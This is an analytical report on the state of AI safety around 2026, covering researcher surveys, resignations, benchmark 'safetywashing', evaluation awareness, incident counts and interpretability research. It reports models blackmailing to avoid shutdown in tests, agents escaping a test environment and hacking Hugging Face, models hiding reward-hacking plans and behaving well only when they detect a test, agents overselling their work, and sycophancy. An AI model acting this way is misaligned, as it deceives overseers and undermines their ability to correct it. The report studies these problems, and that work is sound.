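| February 2026 | 59 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% |

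These surveys don't establish a trend in how worried safety workers are, because the respondents, the kind of disaster and the deadline all changed each time. The first two surveys are the most alike, yet their results differ threefold, which shows how much such changes can affect the answers. The 2024 survey doesn't help establish a trend because its published findings give levels of agreement rather than probabilities.

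Expectations about AGI are slightly easier to compare. Most respondents in 2024 did not expect it within five years, and only 22% in 2026 gave it at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2030. But the people and definitions differed here too, and the results would not show someone's forecast moving from 2045 to 2033, because both dates fall after the cutoffs.

Questioning the same people repeatedly, as LEAP does, would be much more informative. Failing that, some individuals have changed their own views, though in opposite directions. In January 2026 David Dalrymple of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. *Have we already lost?* (2026), an online essay from the same period, reports that its author and people around them had become more pessimistic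 about the safety community's 2024 plan.

### Two public statements

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety declared in a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of academics and technology leaders signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automating AI research could speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing that work. According to Fortune (2026), the letter followed reports that two OpenAI models had escaped from a closed test environment. Signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief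 scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

The second statement contains a more specific request than the first but a weaker claim about danger. The request is for the means to slow down rather than for a slowdown, and the statement doesn't mention extinction. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely could sign it, and someone who signed in 2023 could refuse because they distrust government control of AI. Comparing the two lists of signers therefore can't show whether more people are worried. But many employees, including some of the most senior, were willing to back a practical step that could eventually hold back their own companies.

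Only 76 signatories, about 6%, added a comment, so most signatories' reasons are unknown. Those who commented gave widely varying reasons. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted to establish common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion".

Most signatories probably don't work on safety. Even if all 373 safety staff in Olson's rough count had signed, about 800 signatories would have had other jobs. Olson's figures also imply about 11,000 employees in total, so if the two sources cover the same companies, around 11% of employees signed. The other 89% may have disagreed, worried about their careers or never seen the letter. The number of signatures is slightly uncertain, since another Fortune article (2026) reports more than 1,300.

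### Resignations and warnings

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026) reports that he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic researching pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He had therefore heard what people inside the companies say, but he didn't work on safety.

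Two safety researchers who still worked at Anthropic backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Samuel Marks, who leads its work on scalable oversight, wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned.

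Hubinger's number is lower than the summit's median of 25%, but it covers only extinction, and over ten years instead of more than seventy. Fortune compared Hubinger's number with the 10% that AI Impacts found for losing control of AI, although that question had no deadline. Marks's claim would be easy to test with an anonymous survey of staff at each level.

Coxon left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so he no longer stood to gain from a higher valuation. His case fits poorly with critics' suspicion that AI companies exaggerate the dangers of their products to raise their valuations and to invite rules that would protect them from competitors. Hubinger and Marks still work for the company, but announcing that it has no plan for controlling superintelligence seems unlikely to promote it.

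David Robinson, who led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned from the company after three and a half years, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, he argued that OpenAI finds problems by trial and error and that this "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as its systems become more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports these remarks and OpenAI's reply that it continues to improve its safety measures. In a radio interview, Robinson repeated that OpenAI's culture was broken (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

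Five days after Robinson's essay, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He argued that safety work at these companies was not slowing a dangerous race enough, and that it sometimes conflicted with the aim of making the next model easier to ship. He acknowledged that their staff have far more information and resources than outsiders, but invited them to join efforts like LawZero, his nonprofit, to which Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million. Bengio has an interest in the outcome because he is recruiting for an alternative, but this also means he has a constructive proposal for people who leave.

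A public act that involves giving up shares or a career is more convincing evidence of a person's views than a survey answer. Employees may also know about unreleased models, missed safety checks or arguments with management. They can respond to events within days, whereas surveys of the field have been years apart.

Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, made a stronger argument about earlier departures from OpenAI, including that of Jan Leike, who had helped lead its Superalignment team. It reasoned that if these people really think AI is deadly, they would give up perhaps their best chance to do something about it by leaving only if OpenAI had abandoned its commitment to safety work.

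Leike's departure was evidence about OpenAI, not about whether alignment is solvable. He had first written about his optimism in 2022, before he left. He went on to lead alignment research at Anthropic, and by January 2026 he was more optimistic about alignment than ever. Some people leave safety work because they are optimistic. Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his job in December 2025 because he thought existing methods would be enough and saw "no point" in more speculative alignment research.

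Public acts overrepresent strong views because someone who is mildly worried, or thinks safety work is going tolerably well, has little reason to give up a salary or write an essay. The press then gives the most attention to the most alarming cases. Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within about a day.

One public act can also prompt another. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before he published *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026). He had planned to write about it later, but Coxon's resignation made him want to say more straight away. The two public warnings that week were therefore not independent signs that opinion had changed. Fortune called Coxon's departure at least the fifth notable safety-motivated exit or mass statement since 2023, but five events of very different sizes in three years are too few to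 show a trend.

It is just as hard to tell what researchers think when they say nothing publicly. Coxon told Time that many colleagues had accepted the race as inevitable and were trying to make their own work as safe as possible, even though they thought things might spiral out of control. If he is right, some people who stay are as worried as those who leave.

Departures can also distort later surveys. Suppose a company has 100 safety researchers, 40 of whom are very worried. If 20 of those 40 follow Bengio's advice and leave, only 20 of the remaining 80 are very worried. A survey would show a fall from 40% to 25% even though nobody had changed their mind.

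### How well alignment is going

*Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) makes the most detailed optimistic case. In early 2025, several new models worried Leike because they lied, cheated on programming tests or, in experiments, blackmailed people to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's researchers then found that fairly simple changes to the training data worked well. In their tests, the rate of behaviours such as blackmail has been essentially zero since Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025). Leike also reports broader improvements in models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, as measured by one AI that tries to provoke bad behaviour and another that judges the result.

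Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) agrees that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, by several measures. Garriga-Alonso gives two further reasons for optimism. Models learn from huge amounts of human writing, so they already understand human values fairly well before anyone tries to instil them. AI also improves gradually, so researchers can fail many times and learn from their mistakes.

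Many pessimists accept much of this. Hubinger called most current language models "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which he wrote about ten months before he publicly estimated the risk of extinction. He fears later systems that people can't supervise because they can't follow what the systems are doing. Leike shares that concern and describes present work as alignment "on easy mode". The two differ more in emphasis than in how they describe today's models.

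Their main disagreement is over how much success with current models tells us about much more capable ones. One reply to Hubinger argues that it tells us a lot, because earlier theory predicted that intelligent machines would pursue goals ruthlessly, but the systems people have built behave more like humans. *An Explication of Alignment Optimism* explains that sceptics are unconvinced because long training on difficult tasks, combined with a model's reflection on its own goals, could still produce a ruthless system. Its author basically trusts current models, but mostly because they are too weak to seize power if they tried. That seems a fair objection to treating good behaviour today as strong evidence about superintelligence, though it is still some evidence.

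Leike answers that people only need to build an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. That AI could then work on aligning superintelligence. Humans could still check its work, since it would be no more capable than they are. However, Leike reports little progress on supervising tasks where good answers are hard to define, and alignment research includes many such tasks. A reader added that copies of one model would tend to make the same subtle errors, whereas human scientists catch each other's mistakes partly because they think differently. Leike suggests repeating important results many times, but that would not catch an error that every copy makes.

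People also disagree about what counts as misalignment. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, has argued that current models are misaligned, pointing to agents that oversell their work or misjudge whether they have finished a task. One critic replies that most of these failures reflect limited ability and will fade as models improve, and would reserve the word for lying, scheming or intent to harm. The definition affects how people judge progress, because a model that wrongly reports success has a safety problem under Greenblatt's definition but perhaps only a quality problem under the critic's.

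Researchers also disagree about the value of learning from failure. Garriga-Alonso considers repeated attempts the main reason alignment is easier than people feared. Robinson objects that the failures are growing in scale. Both can be right while mistakes are recoverable, so the dispute is about whether companies will fix each kind of failure before it becomes catastrophic.

That depends on institutions as well as science. The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks safe AI is possible but companies won't build it without regulation, because they would have to make their systems millions of times safer. Greenblatt thinks international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%. Bengio, who wants researchers to leave the companies, is more confident than ever that his project is on a path to AI that stays under human control. Despite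 his optimism, Leike joined the other signatories of the July 2026 statement in asking for ways to control the pace.

Leike, Dalrymple and Garriga-Alonso all made their optimistic statements around the turn of the year, before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so the statements are weak evidence of what they think now. Asking them and the people who raised the alarm in September for new estimates would take very little effort, and would show whether the summer's events changed minds or only made existing worries more public.

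## Attempts to measure whether the research is working

Nobody has a measure of how much AI safety research has reduced risk. Counts of papers, staff and funding measure effort. The disasters that researchers most want to prevent have not happened, but their absence could mean that the research is working, that the danger was never real, or that the danger is still to come.

A useful measure would improve if research lowered the risk, and only then. None of the existing measures fully passes that test.

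### A unit for capability but not for safety

AI capability has a widely used unit, the time horizon. The evaluation organisation METR uses human working time to measure how difficult a task an AI model can complete. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on a set of tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the time people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's method assumes that a model's chance of success falls smoothly as tasks get longer:

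chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for a task, *h* is the model's time horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is two hours and β is 1, the model completes 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

Kwa and colleagues estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that the longest horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a newer, harder set of tasks. A Google DeepMind engineer quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph* called METR's benchmark "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal".

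METR's time-horizon estimates are imprecise. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, according to the online post *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*. The estimated horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes, and the upper end of its uncertainty range was still 2.3 times the estimate, or about 12 hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a later correction that cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

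Equal proportional increases in time horizon don't represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) also notes that its tasks are self-contained, whereas most work that takes people months requires collaboration. But the measured time horizon grew roughly 15-fold, from 110 minutes to 27 hours, so few people who doubt the exact figures would deny that capability has risen a great deal.

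The time horizon has no equivalent for safety, partly because it counts successes, which are easy to observe, while safety depends on failures that may be extremely rare. To be 95% confident that a model fails less than once in a million conversations, a tester needs about three million realistic conversations without a failure. Tasks can also be ordered by how long they take people, but there is no agreed order for dangers as different as blackmail and help with a biological weapon.

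Whether a system is safe also depends on who uses it and for what, since the knowledge that makes a model a good chemistry tutor also makes it more useful to a poisoner. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which is more coherent and knowledgeable than GPT-2 but could be judged less safe because it can produce harmful material, such as weapon designs, that GPT-2 cannot.

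### Benchmark scores and "safetywashing"

A benchmark is a standard set of test questions or tasks. Many benchmarks are presented as measures of safety, and scores on them often rise from one generation of models to the next. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked in *Safetywashing* whether the scores rise because of safety work or because the models are more capable overall.

The researchers first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics and medical questions. They put the scores on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests that best separated the models. They used this combination, which accounted for about 71% of the variation in the scores, as each model's capabilities score. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on each safety benchmark and their ranking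 by capabilities score. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are the same, 0% means they are unrelated, and a negative number means that more capable models tend to do worse on the safety benchmark.

| Benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Progress on supervising AI on tasks that people find hard to check | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
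| TruthfulQA | The model doesn't repeat common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | People would prefer the model's answers | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | The model treats social groups equally | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | The model resists attempts to get round its safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | The model doesn't just repeat the user's opinions | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | The model lacks knowledge that could help make weapons | −87.5% |

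For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. The first four safety benchmarks in the table therefore correlated more strongly with general capability than capability tests typically do with each other. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely reflect capability. A company could improve its scores on those benchmarks by training a larger model, without doing any new safety work. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety.

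Safety training is unlikely to be the main cause of these correlations, at least for TruthfulQA. Companies with the most capable models may also do the most safety training, which would produce the same correlations, but TruthfulQA had a correlation of 69.7% even among base models, which have not yet been trained as chatbots.

A property can also be important even if its benchmark correlates highly with general capabilities. A model that repeats fewer misconceptions is better, but the correlation undermines the claim that safety researchers deserve the credit, since the problem would probably have shrunk without them. The most convincing gains are on benchmarks with a negative correlation. If a new model is more capable than the last but less sycophantic, general improvement is an unlikely explanation.

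A small change in the scoring can decide what a benchmark measures. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. One common score for it, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy among chat models, while another, the root mean square calibration error, had only 20.1%. The reason is that the Brier score adds two things together:

Brier score = average of (confidence − accuracy)² + average of accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

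Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and always says it is 90% confident, while another is right 60% of the time and always says 60%. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the first term is zero. But their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24. Lower is better, so the more accurate model seems better calibrated.

Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark also report its correlation with capability. They don't expect warnings from a benchmark's makers to be enough. For example, Google DeepMind reported one version of the BBQ bias test as a safety result, although that version has a 76.8% correlation with capability and its makers present it only as a point of comparison.

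Later work supports the concern about benchmarks but complicates the remedy. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that three newer benchmarks for AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks, ranked the same 18 models very differently. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the least capable models, came first on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks. But it came last at recognising harmless behaviour on R-Judge, where it correctly cleared only 4% of harmless records. AgentHarm gives a model a better safety score for completing less of a harmful task, whether the model refuses or fails. Some of Llama's apparent safety may therefore be incompetence, the opposite of the problem Ren and colleagues described.

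R-Judge's scoring is also flawed. A program that labels every record "unsafe" gets a headline score of 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results, even though those five can tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. Wang and colleagues also show that small samples can mislead. Among their first seven models, those that did well on AgentHarm tended to do badly at recognising harmless records (a correlation of −0.64), but with 18 models the relation disappeared (+0.02).

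There is also some evidence of real progress. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, reports that training for safe behaviour reduced agents' vulnerability substantially more than general improvement would predict. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) suggests another way to check a benchmark, by instructing a model to adopt a different personality. If its safety score changes while its general knowledge score stays the same, the benchmark probably measures more than ability.

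Even a good benchmark reduces risk only if developers act on its results. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) reports on interviews with people who make safety benchmarks. They had hoped developers would use the benchmarks to guide progress and compare models, but many didn't know whether anyone used them.

### Behaviour in tests

Companies usually publish a safety report with each major model, and many include tests of how the model behaves when it has a reason to lie, cheat or disobey. Comparing the reports over time should show whether models are becoming better behaved. In the most encouraging series of results, which Leike cites, blackmail and similar behaviour by Anthropic's models fell to essentially zero.

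General improvement in capability probably doesn't explain that result. Wang and colleagues tested 21 models from 2024 and 2025 in fictional scenarios where an agent could blackmail someone or leak information, and the more capable models tended to behave worse (a correlation of −0.44). Leike's explanation, that changes to the training data caused the result, is more likely.

But a rate of zero can't fall further, so the test can no longer show whether later models are safer. It also covers only behaviour that someone thought to test. OpenAI's tests missed how readily a version of GPT-4o flattered and agreed with users in April 2025. The model affirmed some users' unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm.

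Outside groups can at least test different companies' models in the same way. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes a Risk Index that averages the results of six tests of dangerous behaviour into a score from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. But the average can improve even when a model becomes much more dangerous in one area. For example, if a model gets 40 points worse on one test, such as a test for help with making viruses, and improves by 10 points on each of the other five, its average still improves.

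The biggest problem is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. The second edition of the Singapore Consensus, an international report on research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, noticed that the model often said it was being tested, and concluded that the tests could not provide reliable evidence of how aligned the model was.

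The effect on a series of results could be large. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test:

measured rate of bad behaviour = true rate × (1 − share of tests recognised)

Suppose two generations of a model both misbehave 10% of the time when they believe a situation is real, and never when they recognise a test. The older one recognises 20% of tests, so testers measure a rate of 8%. The newer one recognises 90%, so they measure 1%. The measured rate falls by a factor of eight, but the newer model behaves no better when it believes the situation is real. More capable models are probably better at spotting tests, so the error is likely to grow over time.

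Nobody knows how much of the improvement in published results comes from models recognising that they are being tested. Testers can remove clues that give a test away, but Bengio and colleagues say it is unclear how reliably future models will recognise well-designed tests.

Training can make a measure misleading in a similar way. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that wrote "let's hack" in its reasoning before exploiting flaws in how its programming work was scored. When the developer trained it to avoid such plans, it learned to disguise them. A count of openly stated plans to cheat would have fallen, which would have looked like an improvement.

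### Published incidents

Incidents happen in real use, so a model that behaves well only in tests can't hide them in the same way. By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. But the number a company publishes depends on four things:

published incidents = tasks × incidents per task × share noticed × share published

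Suppose a company's agents carry out a million tasks in one year and cause one incident per 10,000 tasks, or 100 in all. The company notices 10% of these and publishes half of those it notices, which makes five. The next year, the agents carry out four million tasks and cause half as many incidents per task, or 200 in all. With better monitoring, the company notices 30% of them and again publishes half, which makes 30. The published count has risen sixfold, while the true number of incidents has doubled and the rate per task has halved.

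A rise in published incidents can mean more harm, more use, more openness or, often, a mixture. Readers can't tell which from OpenAI's 19 cases without knowing how many tasks its agents carried out and what share of incidents the company detects. Aviation regulators avoid part of this problem by dividing accidents by flights.

A falling incident count would be just as hard to interpret, because companies that become more secretive may publish fewer incidents even as more occur. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that AI companies' average score on a transparency index rose from 37 to 58 between 2023 and 2024, then fell.

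Surveying the people harmed is useful because their answers don't depend on what companies disclose. Bengio and colleagues cite a UNICEF finding that 1.2 million children in 11 countries said someone had turned their images into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year. Repeating the survey with the same questions would show whether this kind of harm was becoming more common, but this method can't be used for catastrophes that haven't happened.

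Even a perfect count of harm would not be enough to judge whether safety research was working, because developers may ignore the research. Bengio and colleagues say that existing methods could probably have prevented some recent incidents. For example, some deepfakes have spread partly because some commercial services lack effective safeguards, although most reputable developers' closed models refuse to make them. In such cases, research had produced a method that worked, but risk stayed high because companies didn't use it.

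Grades for companies' safety practices partly address this gap. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic came first in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index with a C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. A year earlier, the institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) found that no company scored above a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. These grades reflect whether companies follow the practices that reviewers recommend, so they would improve if every company adopted a recommended safeguard, even if it didn't work.

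### What experts agree on

If research solved a problem, experts should eventually stop listing it as a priority. Comparing the two editions of the Singapore Consensus is a rough way to check whether this has happened. Both cover technical research on general-purpose AI. More than 100 people from companies, universities, governments and civil society contributed to each, after meetings in April 2025 and May 2026.

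| Subject | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Societal resilience (preparing society for failures and misuse) | Part of the chapter on control | A fourth main area |
| Models that anyone can download | Part of the discussion of tampering | A section of their own |
| Evaluation awareness | A brief remark under agent foundations | A topic of its own under evaluation |
| AI agents | Discussed throughout | Their own sections and a companion report |
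| The science of measurement, model editing, "model organisms", corrigibility | A heading for each | No headings |

"Model organisms" are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw, such as a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour, to check whether safety methods can find it. Corrigibility is an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down.

Bengio and colleagues don't call any of the dropped subjects solved, and the 2025 edition cited a survey that found too little research on model organisms. The introduction to the 2026 chapter on development still lists model editing, though the section on it is gone, which suggests that some of the changes are only editorial.

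The additions mostly respond to growing danger. Bengio and colleagues made resilience a main area because misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention alone was not enough. They also warn that several developers can no longer use tests to rule out a high risk that their models could help someone make a biological weapon. They are unsure how much practical value interpretability adds. Citing *Safetywashing*, they warn that methods for supervising very intelligent systems could also help developers build systems that people can't monitor.

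Experts do report some progress. In 2025, Song and colleagues described mixed evidence on how harmful material in a model's training data affects its safety. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues cited an experiment in which removing text about biological hazards from the training data made a model more resistant to later training on that subject, by a factor of more than ten compared with other methods. They also report that leading models make fewer false statements and that attackers now need much more effort to bypass safeguards.

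The two editions agree almost word for word on the hardest questions. Both say that current tests can't rule out a given harmful capability, and that mathematical methods can't yet provide strong assurances about how the most advanced models will behave. The similar wording is some evidence that progress was slow, but people updating a long document also tend to leave sentences unchanged unless someone objects to them.

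A list of priorities only partly passes the test. It would probably change if researchers solved a major problem, but it also changes when new products appear, different people attend or a subject goes out of fashion. Not all contributors to the 2026 edition agreed on how to rank the priorities.

### What citations reward

A citation shows that a later author found a paper worth mentioning. Authors cite papers for methods they can reuse, results they want to beat, claims they dispute and background that readers expect. Citation counts therefore favour early papers on popular topics, and they reward papers on attacks as much as papers on defences.

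Ren and colleagues argue that people tend to treat work by safety teams and famous safety researchers as relevant to safety by default, even when it is close to ordinary capabilities research. If other researchers then cite it as safety work, its citation count will look like evidence that it contributed to safety.

Citations could even fall because research succeeded. If someone found a complete defence against jailbreaks, the paper would be famous, but other work on jailbreaks might be cited less because researchers would move on to unsolved problems.

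### How hard safeguards are to break

The effort needed to defeat a safeguard may be the closest thing safety has to a time horizon. If a skilled attacker once needed ten minutes to get dangerous instructions from a chatbot and now needs ten hours, misuse has become harder, and people can measure the change in hours. A more capable model doesn't automatically score better on this measure, because its abilities may also help the attacker.

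According to Bengio and colleagues, developers have greatly increased the effort needed to break their models' defences, but a 2025 competition still found over 60,000 successful attacks on 19 AI systems in public use. Downloadable models are much harder to protect because users can retrain them. In 2025, Song and colleagues wrote that a few dozen steps of further training could often undo a model's protections. The 2026 edition reports that the best methods for removing dangerous knowledge from a model withstand several hundred steps. These figures cover different methods, so they don't establish a trend, but researchers could measure one by repeating the same attack on new models each year.

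The effort needed to get around safeguards is still an imperfect measure of risk. It can drop suddenly if someone publishes an easy attack, and a strong safeguard on one model does little good if a similar model without safeguards is available. The measure also applies mainly to misuse by people. For systems that might act against people's wishes on their own, the nearest equivalent is how often monitoring catches a model that is trying to avoid detection.

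METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) describes plans to study how the effectiveness of automated monitoring changes with scale. METR also plans to combine such results with tests of dangerous capabilities to assess the near-term risk, across the whole industry, that people lose control of AI. Repeating that assessment every year with the same method would come closer to measuring an outcome than counting papers or incidents does, but it would still depend on METR's judgement of events that nobody has observed.

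## How to tell a change of direction from growth

A change of direction is a lasting shift in what a field works on or why, not just growth or new names for the same work. AI safety has far more papers, staff and money than it had in 2022, but a field can grow while working on the same things, or while dropping an old goal.

### Five signs

| Sign | How it can mislead |
|---|---|
| A topic's share of the work changes, not just its count | Shares depend on how the count divides the field into topics, and a topic can lose share while it grows |
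| New topics appear or old ones end | A new name can cover old work, or new AI systems may have made an old worry testable |
| Researchers say they have dropped a goal | Many people change goals without announcing it, and those who do announce it speak only for themselves |
| Money or trainees move | The move may reflect what one funder or a few mentors prefer |
| The methods, aims or standards of the work change | Someone has to read the work to find out, and may read an unusual sample |

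A topic can grow a lot and still lose share if the field grows faster. The number of safety papers at the three main machine-learning conferences rose about tenfold between 2023 and 2026, so a topic whose papers rose fivefold would have lost half its share of the field.

A change in the work itself is the best evidence because it closely matches the definition. The other signs are easier to collect and are most convincing when several agree.

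### Topics at the machine-learning conferences

The language model that identified 2,328 safety papers at these conferences also gave each paper one topic:

| Topic | Papers, 2019–2026 | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28.2% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 19.6% |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 12.8% |
| Red-teaming | 286 | 12.3% |
| Safeguards | 199 | 8.5% |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 7.0% |
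| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | 2.4% |
| Monitoring | 53 | 2.3% |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | 1.9% |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 1.5% |
| Agent foundations | 27 | 1.2% |
| Six smaller topics | 53 | 2.3% |

Adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. This is weak evidence of a change of direction, because the conferences accepted only 105 safety papers in the first three years, and a handful of papers could have changed the order.

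Researchers didn't abandon adversarial robustness either. It lost the lead because interpretability grew faster. At least 184 of the 298 adversarial robustness papers date from 2023 or later, since there were only 114 safety papers on all topics from 2019 to 2022.

The choice of topic categories also affects the result. Some red-teaming of chatbots continues earlier work on fooling image classifiers, but the count lists it as a separate topic. Adversarial robustness and red-teaming together have 584 papers, a quarter of the total and not far behind interpretability. Interpretability may also look newer than it is, because the language model classified work on explaining ordinary automated decisions as outside safety.

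Other topics that funders consider important hardly appear at the conferences. AI control, for example, has only nine papers, but one of Coefficient Giving's larger grants went to Redwood Research, which *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists as a control organisation.

### Interpretability's turn to practical tools

The clearest change of direction is within interpretability, and it wouldn't be visible in a count of papers by topic. For years, the field's most ambitious goal was to explain completely how a trained model works. The leading teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have now turned to more immediate uses.

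The change began with disappointment over a popular method, the sparse autoencoder. A language model represents many more concepts than it has neurons, its basic computing units, so it stores concepts in combinations of neurons. *The Story So Far*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives an example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". Someone who looks only at neuron 1 can't tell whether the model is representing "cat" or "chair".

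A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo this mixing. It takes the list of numbers *x* that the model computes at some point and rewrites it as a sum of entries from a large dictionary:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each *d* is a pattern of neuron activity that the autoencoder has learned, and each *f* is how strongly that pattern is present. Training pushes the autoencoder to reproduce *x* accurately while keeping almost every *f* at zero. Researchers hope that each entry, called a latent, will match one recognisable concept. Early results were promising, and according to *The Story So Far*, tens of millions of dollars went into interpretability.

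In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether sparse autoencoders were useful for a practical task, detecting harmful intent in chatbot prompts, including jailbreaks. They compared classifiers that used only a few latents with a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns a weighted sum of all the model's activations at one point. If the latents were the model's real concepts, a classifier using just a few of them should not rely on accidental patterns in the training examples and should work better on unfamiliar prompts.

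The training set had 4,046 prompts. The 3,850 test prompts came from other datasets and used different jailbreaks. Some only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

| Classifier | Training prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| One latent | Could not fit them | Much worse than the linear probe |
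| About 20 latents | Could fit them | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |

Further training of the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap. The autoencoder also seemed to lose relevant information, because a linear probe did worse on its reconstruction of *x* than on *x* itself.

Smith and colleagues stopped giving priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders. They didn't think their own result alone justified this, but other groups had found similar problems. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods could match autoencoders even at spotting accidental patterns and poor-quality data, where autoencoders had seemed promising.

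The test favours the linear probe in one respect, because people had already labelled the prompts as harmful or harmless. An autoencoder needs no labels, so it may be more useful when researchers don't know what they are looking for. Smith and colleagues still expected autoencoders to help with unexplained behaviour in models.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced a broader change, saying the team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. They now start with a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI and choose a "proxy task", a related test on today's models that measures their progress. They try the simplest methods first and aim to find out within about two weeks whether an idea is working.

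Their main example is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misalignment in the company's existing tests but had also become much better at recognising when it was being tested. Anthropic's interpretability researchers found a pattern in the model's internal numbers associated with recognising a test. When they subtracted it, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time.

This is a reason to be cautious about the near-zero blackmail rates Anthropic has measured since that model. However, the subtracted pattern could have contained concepts related to misbehaviour, and removing it might then have caused some of the 8%. Nanda and colleagues mention this possibility but don't think it happened.

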